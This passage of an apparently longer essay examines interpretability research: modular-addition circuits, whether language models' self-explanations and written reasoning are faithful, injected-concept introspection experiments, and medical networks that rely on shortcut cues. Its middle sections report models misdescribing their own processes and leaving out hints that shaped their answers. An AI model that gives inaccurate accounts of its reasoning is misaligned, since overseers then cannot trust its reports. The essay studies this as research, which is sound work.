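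Most researchers already guard against this by allowing only simple maps, usually linear ones, which treat each variable as a direction in the activations. Sutter and colleagues point out that the conclusion then depends on the assumption that networks store information this way, which the test itself can't justify. Other evidence can support the assumption for a particular network. In Nanda's network, ten fixed directions were enough to carry the combined angles, and removing them ruined its answers. A researcher with a more complicated map can still use an untrained network as a control. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, the match is not evidence of what the trained one has learned.

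### Accounts that are easy or hard to follow

The fact that an account is easy to follow is not evidence that it is correct. Researchers look for accounts they can follow and seldom publish the ones they can't, so most published accounts will be easy to follow whether or not they are right. People also tend to overrate their understanding of a mechanism, which makes a clear account seem better supported than it is. The Clock is especially appealing because everyone who can tell the time already knows how it works, but it poorly described the network that used the Pizza.

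Scientists can rightly prefer simple theories without preferring ones that are easier to understand, because a theory can have few adjustable quantities and still be hard to follow. Nanda and colleagues fitted only five weights to predict most of the variation in 1.4 million scores, and the prediction could easily have failed. Its success supports their account just as much for a reader who has never understood trigonometry. By contrast, an unrestricted map between an algorithm and a network can make even a very easy algorithm fit anything.

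Being hard to follow doesn't refute an account either. Training rewards a network for correct answers, not for using a procedure people can grasp. Zhong and colleagues note that the circuits in their real networks were more complicated than their tidy explanation of the Pizza algorithm. Critics of the Pizza needed evidence against it, and they have argued from measurements of the networks' activity.

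In 2023, some networks gave correct answers although nobody could explain how. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add perfectly, but only about a third of those with one layer, and roughly a tenth of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in circles by the researchers' strict definition. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left them for later study. Later theories may explain some of these networks.

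## What language models say about how they reach their answers

People often ask language models how they reached an answer. The reply is a claim about the model's mechanism, which the model may have no access to. Language models learn to explain themselves from text in which people explain themselves, so they can fluently describe a process whether or not it took place.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

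Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, works out 36 + 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network and followed the features that led to the answer. They found two routes running side by side:

1. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
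2. The other route finds the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so this method gives the right answer without carrying. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They also traced how Claude reached 95 in this longer conversation, and found that it had used the same features.

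It is easy to check that Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly. The claim that it does so by two parallel routes needs separate evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues supported it with an intervention. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also helps Claude predict the year in certain journal citations. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. But their tracing method relies on an imperfect substitute for the network, and they say it gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

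The third claim is Claude's own statement that it carried the one. The trace is evidence against this, though a trace that misses part of the mechanism could also miss some carrying. A network of this kind could carry, since small transformers trained only on addition have learned to do it. Claude's statement is almost no evidence either way, because Claude would probably have said it carried the one whichever method it had used.

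Lindsey and colleagues explain that the mismatch arises because Claude learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights produced correct sums. Nothing obvious in that training would make the explanation match the method. Geulincx held that whoever doesn't know how to do a thing doesn't do it. By that principle, Claude doesn't add, even though it gives the correct sum, 95.

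### People who give the wrong reasons

People also misreport how they reach their decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. Almost everyone denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and offer whatever reason seems plausible, much as an outsider would.

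Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised this interpretation in 2014. They argued that shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far, and that a shopper who can't tell two pairs apart may simply favour the later one. On this account, position affected only the order in which she looked. If she said she chose the last pair because it seemed the best, she may have described her comparison correctly.

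People's reports are also more accurate when there is a real difference to report. Adam Morris and colleagues compared how much weight people said they gave to each feature of an option with the weight their choices revealed. The correlation was about 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the highest anyone has observed. So people can be quite accurate about some causes of their choices and badly wrong about others, and the same may be true of language models.

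### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike Claude's account of how it adds, this text can help produce the answer, because it becomes input for what the model writes next. The question is how accurately the text reflects the computation behind the answer.

Researchers can change a model's written reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same whatever they do, the written steps probably contributed little.

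They can also plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people by varying the position of the stockings. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is D. If the cue changes the model's answer to D, they check whether its reasoning mentions that influence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, described the cue's influence in 59 per cent of such cases, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also studied reasoning models that year, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

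A rate of 59 per cent is much better than 7, but when a model doesn't mention a cue, a reader still can't conclude that the cue had no influence. The rate also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* reports a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. The model can evidently mention hints, so its silence about the helpful ones isn't a sign that it lacks the ability.

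Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it in ordinary test questions. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Someone who read only one of the arguments might see nothing wrong with it. Models trained to reason in writing were unfaithful less often than others, but the problem did not disappear.

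### Stating preferences learned in training

In most of these tests the researchers know one influence on the answer but not the rest of the process. Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models can describe a decision rule in detail, so they trained in rules of their own. They made up decisions for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, had to choose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher score

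w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where each w is a weight and each a measures how much of that feature the option has. They then fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples included the choices but never the weights.

The models learned the preferences well: the weights inferred from their later choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had drawn. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked how heavily they were weighing each feature. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the models actually used. Common sense doesn't explain this, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the same questions,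 the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

Training on correct reports for half the characters improved the models' reports about the other half, raising the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the best result for people. It also improved their reports about preferences they already had, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Those results are harder to interpret because a model could partly predict its ordinary preferences from what most people like.

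Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning a model to choose flats with high ceilings might also make it more likely to say that high ceilings matter, even if it doesn't inspect how it chooses. Its reports would then still be fairly accurate, but nobody could assume that it would also be accurate about a process it had learned another way, such as addition.

### Noticing an injected concept

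In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could notice changes made to their activations during a conversation, because a model cannot have learned about such changes in training. He recorded a model's activations when he asked it about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations in a new conversation, where he explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

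Injecting a pattern for bread also makes a model more likely to mention bread, and the model could then infer the injection from its own output. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the word, and then named the right word. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

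With results like these, a yes is much stronger evidence than a no. Suppose there is an even chance of an injection, and the model notices 20 per cent of injections and never raises a false alarm. After a yes, we can be nearly certain that there was an injection. After a no, the formula for undiscovered mechanisms, with d = 0.2, still gives a 44 per cent chance that there was one. In one trial where the injected word was "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

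In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights, Qwen and Llama. At the best layer for each result, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9 per cent. For Llama, the figures were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up a plausible account of it.

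Some of the detections may reflect a general readiness to say yes. At one setting, the injections also led Qwen to say 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a readiness to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting, but it might at many other layers.

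Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, identify another problem with Lindsey's experiment. A model could pass by detecting anything unusual, because the only unusual trials were those in which its activations had been changed. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers also offered "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell whether its activations or its prompt had been manipulated.

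This is a good reason to doubt that these models recognise injections as injections. But Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models can't introspect. Lindsey had already allowed that a model might detect only that a thought was unusual in its context. The evidence that models detect something unusual is therefore better than the evidence that they recognise an injected thought, and much better than the evidence for some models' detailed descriptions of how the thought felt.

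A model can also give a wrong answer when its network contains the right information. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which a model denied an injection that had taken place. In its middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but later layers suppressed this increase. Someone who read only the answers would have thought the injection had gone undetected.

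### What a model can put into words

Claude's mistake about addition would make more sense if a model could report only some of what happens inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a division in newer Claude models. For every word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in its activations that has the largest average effect, across 1,000 varied texts, on whether the model will output the word, either immediately or later. They call the part of the activations made up of a few of these directions the J-space.

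Gurnee and colleagues split the activation patterns for various concepts into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Replacing the J-space part of "soccer" with that of "rugby" changed its answer to rugby. Across many categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest of the pattern.

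That difference is less surprising than it looks, since the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on words. Changing the J-space also affected some uses of a piece of information but not others, which is more informative. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named the language correctly. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it said that the passage was in French. But when they made the same replacement and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

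The model could also break lines of text at about the right width while no number appeared in its J-space. When researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear there, and changing them changed the model's answer. So a model can use information that isn't in a form it can report, and a question can put that information into such a form.

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space, in that order, before the answer 49. This complicates the explanation that Claude's method of addition works outside the J-space and that its story about carrying fills the gap. A model might be able to report the results of its steps without being able to report how it carried out each one, much as a person can know at once that 6 and 9 make 15 without being able to say how. The researchers also found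 that swapping small numbers in the J-space often failed to change the answer. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or their method doesn't capture how it represents them.

### What would make a report credible

Claude's claim that it carried digits to add two numbers was probably wrong, but one wrong explanation doesn't show that Claude is unable to report on its own workings. Models that report their preferences poorly do better after training, and models that usually miss an injected concept sometimes name it correctly. A single question about a sum can't show that the ability is absent, because a model with the ability might still answer it wrongly. Researchers would need a test that such a model would very probably pass.

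A model can also succeed at a task that seems to require knowledge of its internal states without having that knowledge. In a 2025 experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, language models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words, before the network had processed them, predicted one kind of label at least as well as the models did. For the other kind, they trained the probe that produced the labels on randomly shuffled examples, so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the most common label.

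A fair test should therefore include an outside observer who has the same text and as much general knowledge as the model. If the observer does equally well, the model's success is no evidence that it has access to its own workings. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. This suggests the first model had information the second lacked. But it could have worked out what it would answer and then described that answer, which doesn't require knowing how it reaches its answers.

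We should also check whether the report depends on the process it describes. Lindsey sets four conditions. The description must be accurate; it must change if the internal state changes; the state must influence the description through the network, not through words the model has already written; and the model must represent the state *as* its own before reporting it. He tests the first three fairly directly but admits that he has not shown the fourth. Singh and colleagues also ask for something like the fourth, because a simple rule that flagged overly large activations could detect injections without representing anything about itself.

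Whether such an alarm counts as introspection matters less to someone who only wants to know if a report is true than to a philosopher of mind, since a smoke alarm can work without understanding fire. But an alarm is evidence only of the one thing it detects, and a model that says it carried the one when adding is describing a whole procedure.

Researchers could test what models say about how they add by fine-tuning several copies of one model, choosing at random which copies learn to carry and which learn to combine an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. They would have to check by intervention that each copy used the method they had tried to teach it. If the copies gave the same answer to every sum, an observer could not tell from the answers which method a copy used. The researchers would then ask each copy how it adds, without having trained it on any explanations. If every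 copy said that it carried the one, that statement would not be evidence of the method it used. If the copies usually named their own method, and changed their account after the researchers switched the method, there would be good reason to believe what they said about addition.

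## Relying on a process nobody understands under new conditions

Someone who only wants correct sums from Claude has little reason to care how it adds, as long as she gives it the kinds of sums that people have already checked. But the method could matter if she wants to add thirty-digit numbers. Carrying works for numbers of any length. The method that Lindsey and colleagues traced combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, and it works only while the estimate is off by less than 5. The two methods agree on small sums but could give very different answers on sums this long.

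Extrapolation means inferring that a process observed in some conditions will also operate in others. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that Claude adds short numbers correctly, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a system which does so can also add long ones. She should then be about 59 per cent sure that Claude can do both, and checking more short sums can't raise that figure above 60 per cent. Not knowing the mechanism gives her almost no reason to doubt Claude's answers to short sums, which she can check, but it may give her a good reason to doubt its answers to long ones.

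### Knowing which conditions matter

Knowledge of a mechanism helped doctors identify which patients were at risk of a bad reaction to the HIV drug abacavir. After American regulators licensed the drug in 1998, about 5 per cent of patients had a severe and sometimes life-threatening reaction, and doctors could not predict which ones. According to Parkkinen and colleagues, researchers noticed that the reaction resembled others in which certain immune molecules present a drug to the body's defensive cells. This led them to a variant of one immune gene, and in 2002 they reported that the reaction occurred only in people who had it. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing the drug.

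The variant is much rarer in some populations than in others, so a reaction rate measured in one country could be far too high for another. A large enough comparison of patients' genes might have revealed this without any theory about the immune system, but the theory gave researchers a reason to look at that gene.

Finding the same mechanism in a new population doesn't show that it will have the same effect there, because something else may cancel that effect. In the early twentieth century the Russian pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow found that cholesterol in food clogs the arteries of rabbits, and he had good evidence that people have the same mechanism. But rats, which like people don't normally eat only plants, didn't develop clogged arteries. Williamson thinks Anitschkow therefore hadn't established that cholesterol in food clogs human arteries, since people might have been protected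 in the same way as rats.

### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers usually study rats because they can't do the same experiments on people, and this creates a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle:

1. To extrapolate from rats to people, we need evidence that the process works in much the same way in both.
2. To have that evidence, we need to know how the process works in people.
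3. If we knew that, we would not need the rats.

We could avoid the circle by assuming that a result carries over unless we know of a relevant difference. But Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least about the two populations.

Steel's solution is to compare the mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. He calls this comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on foods such as maize and peanuts. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find that effect in mice. People exposed to more aflatoxin get more cancer, but something else could explain that correlation, and a trial that fed people aflatoxin would be unethical. Researchers therefore needed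 to know whether people are more like rats or mice, and they compared several stages:

1. *Activation.* The body converts aflatoxin into a reactive compound. This happens in much the same way in all three species, and fastest in mice.
2. *Detoxification.* Mice neutralise the compound extremely well. Rats and people do not.
3. *Damage.* In the livers of rats, the compound attaches itself to DNA at guanine, one of DNA's four bases.
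4. *Mutation.* Cells with this damage often replace a guanine–cytosine pair with an adenine–thymine pair. Researchers found this mutation in living rats and in human cells grown in the laboratory.

People resemble rats at the stage where rats and mice differ most, so rats are the better guide. Someone who compared only the first stage might have expected mice to be most at risk.

The researchers did not have to follow the whole process in a living person. Steel adds that if any difference at an early stage must show up at a later one, they need to compare only the later stage. This reduces how much they need to know about people, but they still need some knowledge to judge where differences are likely, and they could miss a second route to cancer that bypasses the stages they compared.

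The same kind of comparison can also give a reason not to extrapolate. D-limonene, a substance in citrus peel, causes cancer in male rats. Williamson reports that the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not extend this result to people, because the damage depends on a protein that only male rats have.

The philosopher Donal Khosrowi doubts that comparative process tracing helps much with economic policy, because explaining an effect that has already occurred is different from predicting one that has not. People had been eating aflatoxin for a long time, so researchers could look for its traces in their bodies. But nobody can inspect the later stages of a policy's effects before a government introduces the policy.

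### Accurate tools without explanations

Moving a neural network to a new hospital is easier in one way than applying results from rats to people. The network's weights stay the same, so the same image will get the same answer at either hospital. But the new hospital's images may look different, and a pattern that indicated disease at the old hospital may not indicate it at the new one. If the network is opaque, doctors don't know which patterns it relies on, so they don't know which ones to check.

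In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should not demand explanations before they use an accurate system. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can expect engineers to explain why a bridge will stand, because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease.
2. In medicine, the results of careful tests are therefore often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.
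3. Doctors rightly use drugs that work in trials, even if nobody knows how they work.
4. They should treat a diagnostic system the same way if tests show that it is more accurate than the alternatives.
5. Rejecting it for a less accurate system that people can understand would harm patients.

One of London's examples is radical mastectomy. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, and they continued until trials showed the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

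In a Swedish trial published in 2025, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without an AI system. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without it, and they had far fewer scans to read when they used it. A hospital with similar patients and equipment might find fewer cancers if it refused the system, so it would need a better reason than not understanding how the system works. But the trial used only one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, so it is weaker evidence about hospitals with other machines.

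London would accept this limit. He wants regulators to approve each system only for the tasks researchers have tested it on, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. He also wants developers to test systems on data from several places, and hospitals to keep checking them afterwards. His argument therefore supports using opaque systems where they have a good record, but it does not support assuming that they will perform as well elsewhere.

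Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard object that the most accurate system may not be the best one for patients, because a doctor may make better decisions with a slightly less accurate system if she can understand its advice. This may well be true of some systems, but a trial that measures patients' health would settle the question without anyone having to decide how much explanations matter in general.

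*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends trust in computer simulations on similar grounds. A simulation may take too many steps for anyone to check them all. Under Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, a researcher can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If the machine reliably makes good coffee, the next cup will probably be good, whether or not the drinker knows how the machine works.

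Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match observations;
- agreement between simulations built in different ways;
- the past successes and failures of the methods used to build it;
- the judgement of experts.

They also require reasons to think these checks are reliable, but admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the view to medical AI, and Durán, in *Beyond Transparency*, extends it to algorithms in general.

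Some of this evidence is weaker for neural networks. Programmers can compare a simulation of an epidemic with the equations they meant it to solve, but nobody writes equations for how pneumonia looks in an X-ray. Durán and Formanek describe two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy that closely agreed about its timing, which is a good reason to trust the result. But two networks trained on the same X-rays may agree because both rely on the same misleading cue.

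Durán and Formanek also limit their claim to similar situations, and warn against moving a method that worked in one field to a completely different one. But to know whether a new hospital is similar in the relevant ways, we have to know which similarities affect how well the network works, so we face the extrapolator's circle again.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Human decision-makers, including doctors and judges, are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that people demand too much transparency from machines because they overestimate how transparent other people are. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but people often misreport the causes of their decisions, as shoppers choosing stockings apparently did in a study by Nisbett and Wilson. We still don't ask the judge to explain what happened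 in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that we should usually accept the same kind of explanation from a machine, one that cites its apparent aims and the information it used.

Some evidence suggests that people overestimate how well they understand each other. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how those people decide. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth.

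Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, think that a double standard for algorithms and people is sometimes justified. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and the stability system pushed its nose down. We could explain this in terms of aims and information by saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, but that would omit the crucial fact that the system's design relied heavily on a single sensor. They add that engineers can usually inspect and change a program's design more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain, and so have a greater responsibility to do so.

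The crash illustrates why the conditions in which a system works matter, since the design was dangerous only when the sensor failed. It is less helpful for deciding what to demand of neural networks, because Boeing's engineers chose to rely on one sensor and could look up that choice, whereas nobody chooses what a network's weights will respond to. Zerilli has since considered when decisions need deeper explanations than he and his colleagues usually ask for.

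In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) argues that people who give a reason for a decision often try to live up to it afterwards. A manager who says she hired someone for his experience may give more weight to experience next time, even if his charm had really swayed her. Her explanation could then help us predict what she will do, despite being wrong about the past. The programs that generate explanations for opaque systems typically leave those systems unchanged. Peters claims only that this difference sometimes makes people more transparent than machines, which seems right.

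In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts that people and machines may be equally transparent but denies that they are equally safe. Human thinking evolved slowly and works much the same way in everyone, so we have a fair idea of how it goes wrong. AI systems change quickly, and people train them on different data for different purposes. He argues that a machine's hidden processes could therefore lead to decisions that no person would make. If AI systems were as stable and familiar as people, Hill would no longer call for them to be more transparent.

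Suppose a radiologist and a network have each read 10,000 X-rays from one hospital with equal accuracy. Not knowing how either did it gives us no reason to prefer the radiologist for the next X-ray from that hospital. The parity argument therefore works for that hospital, but not for a different one. Radiologists have been changing hospitals for generations, and we know that they look for signs of disease in the lungs and would not diagnose pneumonia from the hospital's label on the film. We don't know this about a new network unless someone has checked.

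Our knowledge of radiologists also has gaps. In 2013 Trafton Drew and two colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans, and 20 of the 24 radiologists searching the scans for cancer failed to report the gorilla. Networks are easier to test, because every copy of a network is identical and researchers can test one copy on a million images. But any flaw in the network will also be present at every hospital that uses it.

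### A network that recognised the hospital

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues published a study of a neural network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained it on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, then tested it on new images from both places and from Indiana University. Its score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without, so guessing would score 0.5 on average and a perfect network would score 1. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training sites and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Few of the Indiana patients had pneumonia, so the Indiana score is uncertain, but even the top of its 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.885, is below 0.931.

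About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the NIH. A program given only the hospital each image came from would therefore have scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues also found that a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

To test whether this explained the drop, they changed the training data. When they selected images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score at its own hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a cue. It must also have used other cues, because all the Indiana images came from the same place and it still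 did much better there than guessing.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In 2024 Peter Schilling and two colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. On the same scale, the networks scored 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Knees contain no plausible sign of either habit, so the networks had presumably picked up other differences between patients, such as where they had their X-rays taken. That year, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues also found that networks corrected to treat groups of patients more equally at one hospital were often no longer fairer at other hospitals.

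Large general-purpose models can have a similar problem. In 2025 Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft reported that leading models often answered questions about medical images correctly without seeing the images, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so we can't infer from the results how often current models rely on irrelevant cues, but the results are a good reason to check.

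### Better explanations or more tests

These results could suggest that doctors should insist on explanations, and so could a well-known case from 2015. Rich Caruana and colleagues described systems that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia and had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. But a hospital that used the estimates to decide who could go home would have taken away the care that made the estimates accurate. Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a slightly less accurate model that doctors could read and correct.

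London replies that the system correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was the question its data could answer. He thinks the mistake would be to use it for a different question, and that testing it on that question would reveal the problem. This is a good reply if someone runs the test before patients depend on the answer. A doctor who could read the model would have noticed the strange result about asthma sooner.

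The best objection to relying on explanations is that a shallow or mistaken one may predict failures less well than broad testing would. Williamson's account of DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, illustrates the risk. By 1982 researchers had established that it causes cancer in animals. In 2000 the International Agency for Research on Cancer lowered its rating of the danger to people, because the chemical seemed to cause tumours in rats and mice through a mechanism irrelevant to humans. By 2011 researchers had evidence of other pathways, some relevant to humans, and the agency raised the rating again. Explanations of neural networks could easily be incomplete in the same way, since current methods can miss parts of a computation or support several incompatible accounts of it.

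Broad testing can justify relying on a process that nobody understands. Suppose researchers try a network at 30 randomly chosen hospitals and it works at all of them. If it failed at one hospital in ten, the chance of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. They can therefore be fairly confident that it would work at most other hospitals of the same kinds, even if they don't know how it works.

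But hospitals that volunteer for tests are not a random sample, and no test can include scanners that haven't been invented yet. A partial explanation can help with both problems. Nobody has fully explained the network that Zech and colleagues studied, but anyone who knows that it used the hospital as a cue can predict errors wherever the link between image source and disease changes.

Researchers can also test whether an explanation is good enough for this purpose. They could give one group of people the explanation and another group only the network's past scores, then ask both to predict at which new hospitals the network will do badly. If the first group predicts no better than the second, the explanation gives doctors no extra reason to trust the network at a hospital where nobody has tried it.
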